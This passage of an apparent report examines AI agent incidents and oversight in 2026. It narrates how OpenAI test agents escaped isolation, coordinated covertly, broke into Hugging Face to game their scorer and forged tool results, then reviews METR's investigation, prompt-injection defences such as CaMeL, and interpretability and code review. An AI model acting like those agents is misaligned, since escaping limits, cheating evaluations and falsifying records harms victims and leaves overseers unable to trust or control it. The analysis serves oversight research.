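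The Act also assigns its duties to companies in fixed roles, whereas an agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's tools. Jenkins and colleagues argue that the problem is more the difficulty of making these duties work across several companies than a lack of duties. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect the model.

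Many agents will fall outside these duties. An agent that only files expense claims probably isn't high-risk, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. The most serious agent incident of 2026 happened during that kind of testing.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach?

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder broke into part of its production systems. The company detected the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise.

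Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack. The company recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence and identify the stolen credentials. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because the log was full of attack commands and their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Its later technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions recovered from the attacker's logs on a code sandbox.

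On 16 July Hugging Face knew in detail what the intruder had done, but not which model was behind it or who was running it. The answer was in OpenAI's records. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and agents in the test had left their isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had already received several warnings by then:

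| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report gives no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in the hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
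| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the same test | Investigated and stopped the tests |

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in nine days later, on 20 July. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store during its own investigation. Each company had about half of the evidence, and the link emerged only because they shared what they had found. The public learned of it on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) published its first notice.

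OpenAI's main failure, then, was in how it interpreted and acted on its records. The June responders worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

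OpenAI had also kept the agents' chains of thought, in which they openly discussed cheating. Its automated monitoring of this reasoning had focused on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research tests. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and says that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI was judging the system against an attack it had already studied. An alert also did reach a responder in June, two weeks before the breach, and the test continued.

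### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. Their investigation is the most detailed outside study of an agent incident so far, and a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

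The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for a broader set, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 that it had found with a simple search for use of the message board. The new transcripts helped the investigators correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

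To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. METR estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see a little over 90% of that activity. Other auditors could use the same method, since it compares two records instead of relying on the company's assurance.

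Some of the evidence the investigators wanted did not exist or was unavailable to them. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Part of an agent's record could be lost when its environment reset. The investigators also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. As a result, nobody outside the company could replay a run with one message removed to see whether that message had drawn an agent into the attack.

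METR found that agents had also falsified the result of a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments, but better forgeries would be harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

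The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it's unlikely that they did either, but can't rule it out.

Nobody could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a lot of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one did not make clear that a plainly deceptive action was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but is not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

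### The same attack, three explanations

The investigations disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had only a record of their actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's inference that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and expected to find the test's datasets and reference solutions on Hugging Face. That inference is natural, since the log shows an intruder downloading a file of test material.

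METR also read the agents' chains of thought and concluded that the agents had little need to steal the correct answers, because they had already worked out how to generate them. According to METR, the agents expected the scoring program to check *how* they had obtained the answers, and hoped to learn more about that program from records on Hugging Face. OpenAI, which had the same chains of thought and more, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

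METR supports its account with more detail about what the agents wrote, although how far written reasoning reflects what caused an action is still an open question. Which account is right matters because hiding the answers better would have removed the motive if the agents were looking for answers, but would have made no difference if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Who set the terms?

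OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the review covered 7 to 13 July. METR's report puts the official start at 26 June, but almost every transcript it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's safeguards and response. METR therefore independently checked what the agents did in the crucial week, but the account of what OpenAI knew beforehand comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

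OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that while editing it was also concerned that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion of the report, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

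According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has described a more ambitious kind of investigation that would trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR, which could do neither at OpenAI, expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

### Two cases with fewer dates

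Two other cases from 2026 show how much outsiders depend on the developer to report an incident when the victim doesn't. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations dating back to April.

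| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| First report to outsiders | 16 July, by the victim | 10 September | 30 July, by the developer |
| Delay | 5 days | 84 days | At least 91 days for evaluations in April |
| Outside reconstruction | Detailed, by the victim and by METR | No comparable investigation | No comparable investigation |
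| Still uncertain | Why the agents attacked; whether they altered records | How much of the delay came before anyone noticed | The same |

A long delay between the access and the report can have several causes. The system may have recorded nothing that would reveal the access, which calls for better logs. It may have recorded the evidence but nobody looked, which calls for better monitoring. Or somebody may have looked, understood what had happened and waited before telling anyone, which calls for a legal deadline. The dates of the access and the report show only the total delay. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published enough dates to divide it into stages: eight days from the break-in to the alert that led to its discovery, one day to link the alert to the break-in, and one more to tell the public.

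A deadline wouldn't help with the first two problems. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company normally has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of a breach of personal data to report it to the regulator. A company that doesn't read its logs can take months to notice a breach and still report it on time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders might learn of such events sooner if some of them worked inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. As far as is publicly known, by early October neither company had evaluators in place under the pledge or had published what the evaluators would be allowed to see.

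METR's visits suggest that outside evaluators would need to choose their own data, since the investigators' understanding improved considerably once they had more than the transcripts OpenAI first selected. The evaluators would also need a way to preserve and rerun a model after an incident, even if the company has withdrawn it from ordinary use. They would need permission to publish findings the company dislikes, and a position that doesn't depend on the company inviting them back.

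Access to live alerts may matter most. On 27 June, an evaluator who could see the security team's alerts could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, although the decision would still have been OpenAI's. Access to only the models and test results would have given the evaluator no reason to suspect a problem.

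## Can AI-run systems be designed so that people can read them?

An evaluator who sees every alert still has to infer why an agent acted from what it did. Engineers can avoid some of this work by building the system so that people can read the part that makes decisions. They have tried having AI write a short program to run in place of a neural network, replacing a complicated model with a simple one, making an agent's intentions visible, and having people read a specification while a machine checks that the software meets it.

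### A scheduling rule that fits on one line

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, those processors go to waste because no more jobs fit. A good scheduling rule therefore uses up a machine's processors and memory at about the same rate.

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) how they found such a rule. In the system of that name, a language model proposes changes to a working program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the model as a starting point for further changes. For scheduling, the evaluator was a simulator that used historical records of Google's jobs and machines. The search produced this score for each machine that could take a job:

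score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives.

School algebra is enough to work out what the rule does. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more than 2 when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the processors and memory.

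| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 36 gigabytes of free memory but only 2 free processors. Machine C ranks above A because the first two terms favour emptier machines.

DeepMind tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. By the company's own measurements, the rule keeps an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources from going to waste. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year.

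The engineers considered training a neural network with reinforcement learning, as was done for Decima, but chose the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If a job goes to an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the scores herself. The rule can also do little harm, since it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad score could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory.

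A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described further uses of the system inside the company. The system took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for choosing which data to drop from a full cache (a small, fast store). It also improved the rules Google's Spanner database uses to reorganise its files, and reduced extra writing to storage by 20%.

Researchers outside Google can now do similar work cheaply. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied open-source systems of this kind to ten problems in computer systems and reported spending no more than $30 on each. One of the resulting programs spread work across graphics processors 13 times faster than the best known method, but on another problem, moving data cheaply between clouds, the AI didn't improve on the human solution. The researchers say they readily understood all the programs,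 partly because little code was involved. One program used a method that Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1792 for dividing seats in Congress among the states, so anyone who recognises it can look up how it works. They leave for future research whether people will still understand the results when AI changes many components at once.

### Short programs that experts can't explain

Even a short program can be very hard to understand. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines programs from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. The programs pack items into bins as the items arrive, which is similar to assigning jobs to machines. They need slightly fewer bins than the usual rule, best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it.

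One program packs items of sizes 20 to 100 into bins with a capacity of 150. It has eleven branches, which set a bin's priority based on how much space the item would leave. By comparing the priorities, Herrmann and Pallez found that the program uses a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units of space, and otherwise looks for one where it would leave more than 21, never choosing a bin in between. Removing five of the branches would not change where any item is placed.

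This works because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left will never receive another item, and those 15 units are lost. The code doesn't include this fact about the items, so someone who knows only the code can predict what the program will do but can't see why it beats best fit. Google's scheduling rule has the same limitation. The formula shows that the rule favors emptier machines, but not why this recovers more capacity at Google than filling machines one at a time.

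A second program is only a few lines long but was much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, for no apparent reason. Herrmann and Pallez gave up on reading the code and compared the program's choices with those of a familiar rule, item by item. They found that, unless an item fits exactly, the program tends to avoid bins where the item would leave less than about 20 units free, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They point out that a complete black box would have required the same kind of experiment.

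They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, one for what counts as a tight fit and one for how much space must remain when the fit isn't tight. With the best settings, it used 0.7% fewer bins than the first program and 0.1% fewer than the second, and they could tune it in minutes on a laptop. FunSearch's programs were useful to them mainly as evidence that best fit could be beaten, and they concede that knowing this probably helped.

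The way these systems search can make the problem worse. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) reports that the model adds a little at every round, so the logic of its scheduling rules becomes harder and harder to interpret. Three experienced specialists examined the best programs that *VRPAgent* (2025) generated for planning delivery routes, but its developers say they still cannot fully explain how the code achieves its results.

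*CACHEFORGE* (2026) generated 10,687 cache policies in C++ and recorded each change with the model's explanation for it, so an engineer can find out when a puzzling line appeared and what it was supposed to do. But the explanation may not be the real reason the line improves performance.

*Autopoiesis* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the rules that schedule other language models on a cluster as the workload changes. Even if every version is clear, an engineer who understood last week's rules might have to work out this week's from scratch.

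The search can also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), this often happens in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The developers added an AI critic that looks for common loopholes before the search begins, but new ones still appeared. Someone who reads the code can see a trick like this, which would be far harder to find in a neural network's weights.

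### Simple models instead of complicated ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. The article, which appeared in a journal in 2019, takes most of its examples from medicine and criminal justice. In slides for a talk of the same title, Rudin (2021) describes Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of an error in his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He could have calculated the score himself if it had been based on a short public list of points.

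An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. If it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. When the two disagree, the explanation is wrong, and the reader usually can't tell when this happens. Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate than black boxes, and that the belief that they are leads many people to accept flawed explanations. In her example, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a black-box model.

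Computer scientists have also tried to turn existing networks into something readable. In 2020 Zili Meng and colleagues presented Metis, which converts neural networks that manage internet traffic into decision trees, or series of yes-or-no questions that end in a decision. One of these networks, Pensieve, chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. An engineer can extract a tree from it as follows:

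1. She runs the network and records each situation, such as the connection speed and the amount of video already downloaded, along with the quality the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm finds the question that best separates the recorded choices, such as "Is there more than ten seconds of video in reserve?" It divides the records by their answers and repeats the process on each group.
3. She lets the tree choose the quality. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, such as an almost empty reserve. She records what the network would do there, adds these examples and grows the tree again.
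4. She removes branches that make little difference, so that the tree is small enough to read.
5. She measures how often the tree and the network agree in new situations. Researchers call this the tree's fidelity.

The trees performed almost as well as the networks. The tree for Pensieve helped the researchers notice that the network rarely chose two of its six available qualities.

In 2022, Arthur Jacobs and colleagues used a similar method in Trustee, a tool for checking whether security classifiers have learned what their makers think they have. They examined a neural network that distinguishes encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic. The tree showed that the network could do this from a few bytes that reflected how researchers had recorded the data. Another classifier was supposed to detect Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. In the training data,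 the attacker had kept the connection open for unusually long, and the classifier relied on this. When Jacobs and colleagues produced attacks that closed the connection normally, the classifier missed them.

Both classifiers had scored almost perfectly in ordinary tests because the test data contained the same clues. An attacker who discovered the Heartbleed shortcut could have avoided detection just by closing the connection.

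How far an engineer can trust the tree depends on how she uses it. If she runs the tree instead of the network, fidelity hardly matters, because only the tree's own performance counts. If she keeps running the network and uses the tree only to explain it, a fidelity of 99% still means that the explanation is wrong for 10,000 out of every million decisions, possibly including the most important ones. For example, if one connection in a thousand contains a secret trigger that makes the network let an attacker through, a tree that ignores the trigger could still agree with the network 99.9% of the time.

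Trustee avoided much of this problem because Jacobs and colleagues used the tree to identify suspected flaws, then tested the classifier itself for them. The Heartbleed finding is convincing because the classifier failed on the new attacks, and it would hold even if the tree were wrong about many other connections. The method is less useful for showing that a classifier has no shortcuts, since pruning may have removed the branch that would reveal one.

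More recent work uses a language model to write the simple version. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) used a language model to control how fast a computer sends data over a network, then gave GPT-5 the logs and had it describe the behaviour as rules. According to these rules, the controlling model speeds up only when no data is being lost, delays are stable and throughput isn't falling. It slows down a little after a small loss and more after a large or persistent one. The paper reports that the rules closely match what the model did in the simulations. But GPT-5 wrote them from logs of those same simulations, so the match doesn't show whether they would hold on an unfamiliar network.

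### Plans written as code

The expense agent can't be written as a decision tree, because nobody could list the yes-or-no questions that separate every possible email or invoice. People can still make the agent's plan readable. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with CaMeL, which they designed as a defence against prompt injection.

CaMeL uses two language models. The "privileged" model sees the employee's request but none of the material an attacker could have written, and it turns the request into a program. If she asks it to pay the Grand Hotel's invoice, the program might be:

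```
invoice = read_file("hotel_invoice.pdf")
amount = extract(invoice, "total due")
account = supplier_register("Grand Hotel").account
pay(account, amount)
```

The `extract` step calls the "quarantined" model, which reads the invoice but can't use any tools. Suppose the invoice contains the hidden line that tells an assistant to change the hotel's bank details. The quarantined model may well try to follow that instruction, but it can only return a value for `amount`. The plan has no step that edits supplier records, and the hidden line can't add one because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the invoice.

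Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. Here it labels `account` as coming from the company's register and `amount` as coming from the invoice. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the company's policies. One policy might let the agent pay only accounts from the register. If the plan had taken the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would have stopped the payment or asked the employee about it.

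This also reduces the dependency explosion that makes ordinary traces hard to audit. In CaMeL, an auditor can see that the amount depended on the invoice but the account number didn't.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with "comparable" performance on the tasks. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, and typically used almost three times as much text.

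Some requests don't fit this design. If the employee writes "do whatever the client asks in his email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without information from the email. It could get a list of tasks from the quarantined model, but then the attacker would be helping to write the plan.

An attacker can also supply false data without changing the plan. The hidden line could make the quarantined model return €4,000 instead of €400, and the program would overpay the hotel. The company could require approval for any amount that comes from an invoice, but employees would then have to approve almost every payment and might stop reading the prompts. Someone has to write these policies and decide how strict they should be.

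The plan is also readable mainly to people who can read code. An accountant could probably follow the four lines above, but she would need a translation of a longer plan with loops and conditions. Even then, she would learn what the agent was going to do and where it would get its information, but not why the model produced that plan rather than another.

### Actions that reveal the goal

People often work out what someone is doing from the first thing he does. Suppose a meeting has moved, and the employee tells the agent to sort out her hotel booking. She thinks it is equally likely to change the dates or to cancel. The agent first opens the hotel's calendar of free rooms. It would do this with probability 0.8 if it meant to change the dates and 0.1 if it meant to cancel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is changing the dates is now

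(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If the agent had begun by logging in, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, because it must do that in either case. A legible planner chooses actions that make its goal clear early, so it would look at the calendar first if the hotel lets visitors see it without logging in. If she wanted to cancel, she could then stop the agent before it changed anything.

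*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes how to use standard planning software to find plans that reveal their goal. The program generates up to 200 plans for reaching the goal and shows each one, step by step, to a simulated observer. For every goal the planner might have, the observer compares the shortest possible plan with the shortest plan that includes the actions so far. Suppose the shortest possible plan takes 10 steps for each of two goals, but including the actions so far raises this to 12 steps for the first goal and 20 for the second. The first goal is then more likely, because the actions would be a long detour on the way to the second. The program chooses the plan that best reveals its goal on average over all the steps, with an optional penalty for length.

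The method was tested on nine standard sets of planning problems. Without the penalty, its plans scored 1.54 times as high for legibility as the shortest plans but were 2.09 times as long. With a small penalty, they scored only 1.16 times as high and were still 1.36 times as long. A larger penalty removed almost all of the gain in legibility.

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of problem. When the observer could see every action, legibility rose by a factor of 1.58 on problems about loading a ferry, and plans became 1.3 times as long. On problems with toy blocks, it rose by a factor of 2.44, but plans became more than six times as long, partly because the planner could repeat loops of actions that signalled its goal without bringing it any closer. On grid problems, plans became a third longer but legibility barely rose.

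Persiani and Hellström used a program as the observer in these tests and left tests with people to future work. A 2015 study by Anca Dragan and colleagues offers some evidence from human participants, who worked more smoothly with a robot arm when its movements made clear what it was reaching for.

Legible planning suits a cooperative agent in a situation with few possible goals, but it offers little protection against an agent that is hiding something. Such an agent can use the same calculation to choose the actions that reveal least, and other researchers have built planners that do this. How much an action reveals also depends on what the observer already expects. If the employee had thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the agent would change the dates, seeing it open the calendar would have raised that probability to less than 1%. She would give zero probability to a goal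 that never occurred to her, whatever the agent did.

### Reading the specification instead

In formal verification, a person writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must do, and a machine checks a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input. The person doesn't have to read the program or the proof. This is particularly attractive when AI writes the code, because AI can now also write long proofs, such as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

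Verification also works well with the other designs. For example, a small decision tree is much easier to verify than a neural network. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) mentions VIPER, a 2018 method for extracting formally verifiable trees from trained networks. An engineer could prove that such a tree never sends a job to a full machine, which is a stronger guarantee than any number of successful tests.

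However, a proof is only as good as the specification. Suppose the company wants to enforce its nightly hotel cap and writes:

for every claim *x*, amount(*x*) ≤ cap

An agent that splits a hotel bill into two claims satisfies this perfectly. The company should have limited the total for each employee, hotel and night:

for every employee *e*, hotel *h* and night *n*, the sum of amount(*x*) over all claims *x* for *e*, *h* and *n* ≤ cap

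This version stops the split but also blocks claims for parking, which the policy allows separately. The company could add an exception for parking, but the agent might then file part of the room charge as parking. The proof would be valid each time. A system that automatically searches for a program that meets the specification is likely to find such gaps, as AlphaEvolve did when it found that it could redefine "length".

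Experts also make mistakes when they specify and verify software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that researchers had formally verified, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from errors in specifications and verification tools, and from false assumptions about the software around the verified part, such as the operating system and network. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

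A specification can also be so long that it isn't much easier to read than the program. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. The program has about 8,700 lines of C, and its most abstract specification has about 4,900 lines in a logical language that few programmers know. The work took around 20 person-years. AI may make proofs take much less work, but somebody still has to decide whether those 4,900 lines describe what people want. If a model writes the specification as well, that person has to check a long document they didn't write.

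### What readability costs

Caching provides good evidence for Rudin's view that readable designs don't always perform worse. Xia and Nixon (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Heuristics*, kept a simple hand-written rule for deciding what to drop from a cache and trained a model only to adjust the rule's settings periodically. On 1,035 records of real use, the combination was 26% more efficient than the rule with fixed settings and 8% more efficient than the best existing learned policy. It was also safer, increasing the rate of cache misses over the most basic rule by at most 0.8%, compared with up to 8.8% for the learned policy.

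An engineer can read the rule and its current settings but cannot see how the model chose them. Xia and Nixon call the choices interpretable because a language model can supply a rationale, but Rudin distrusts this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

Other gains have been much smaller. In *AgentServeSim* (2026), a language model rewrote the code that schedules agents' work, and the average time to finish a job fell by 2.8%. Rewriting the code that decides how long to keep an agent's data in memory reduced the time by 0.5%. Results from different systems are also hard to compare because some researchers test their programs against very basic rules and others against the best published systems, according to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of such work. A large improvement over a weak rule doesn't show that readable code performs as well as a good neural network.

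In most of the successes, the program receives a few meaningful numbers, such as free memory, and engineers can measure its performance in a simulator. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers not to use the system if they have only a plain-language description or non-working code. Scheduling, caching and routing meet these conditions, but many of the tasks people want agents to do don't. Nobody has written a short rule that can read a crumpled receipt or tell whether an email is a polite refusal. Engineers need an opaque model for such tasks, but they can limit what depends on it.

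In the expense agent, ordinary code could enforce the nightly cap, and an interpreter could restrict payments to registered suppliers. The model would still have to decide whether "valet service" on a hotel bill means parking, which the company pays for separately, or having a suit pressed, which it doesn't pay for. The readable parts would process either answer correctly, so the company would pay the wrong amount if the model chose the wrong meaning.

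## Who understands software that AI has written?

The code that enforces a hotel cap or checks a payment is ordinary software that an engineer can read. Models increasingly write this kind of code, so it may go into use before anyone has read it.

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-line program that pays approved expense claims, with clear names and helpful comments. One night it starts paying some hotels twice. An engineer who knows the program may remember that it retries a payment when the bank is slow to respond, and check there first. If nobody has ever read the program, an engineer has to start at the top. At an assumed careful reading speed of 400 lines an hour, she would need twelve and a half hours to read it once. Meanwhile, the company has to either keep paying some hotels twice or stop all payments.

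Maintenance and security review also require someone who has read the code. A developer who wants to add a second currency has to know which parts of the program treat every amount as euros. A security reviewer looks for unintended ways into the program, which a description of its purpose won't include.

### How much code goes unread?

By early 2026, AI generated about half of the new code at Google, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens to code review when developers use AI. It analyses data from January 2024 to April 2026 on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

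The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before they become part of the shared code. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

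| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before, about 11 had no human review. It now produces about 310 in the same amount of time, and about 99 of those have no human review, which is nine times as many.

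The share of pull requests that the company merged (accepted into the shared code) stayed almost flat, and so did the share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change. If AI had filled the code with obvious faults, reverts should have risen, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But both measures give little evidence of whether people understood the code. About half of all pull requests had a human approval without any comment, and the record doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or approved it after two seconds. A revert shows only that somebody noticed a problem. Faults that take a year to appear, or that only an attacker discovers, affect neither measure.

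Some reviewers evidently paid attention to AI-authored changes. These changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size, and received about 9% more comments.

Results from open-source software are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without an explicit review. In the AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

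The person who asked for the code might read it even if no reviewer does. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had built software with agents. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it to the project, and 15 had read 20% or less. The students were under pressure to meet a deadline and a target for the amount of code, which one student said was 100,000 lines. Professionals may read more, although the company in He and colleagues' study had also set a target.

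### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased version of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked on it at a time, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed a year.

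Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which confirms that the new version is in public use.

If one person read 400 lines an hour for six hours a day, reading as many lines as the original contained would take

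535,496 / (400 × 6) ≈ 223 working days

The reading speed is an assumption, but someone who read twice as fast would still need 112 days. The Rust version is longer, at about 780,000 lines, and would take 325 days at the slower speed. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take more than three hours to read at the slower speed.

Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux, and he merged the code only after it passed the suite on every platform. Two more copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original.

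He had asked for a close translation so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. This is a good reason to think his team still knows how Bun works, but it doesn't apply to a new program. It has limits even for Bun, because the team has found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line adds a file to a list and checks the result. In Zig the line always runs, but Claude translated it with a Rust command that the compiler leaves out of finished products, so those products no longer added the file. Someone who knew the original could easily have read the new line and seen nothing wrong.

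The move to Rust also reduced how much code people need to read to check for memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun, except in passages marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for avoiding them. These passages contain about 27,000 lines, which the same reader could read in about 11 days. She would also have to read some of the surrounding code. The compiler can't tell whether the program does what its users want.

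### Do people understand code they had a model write?

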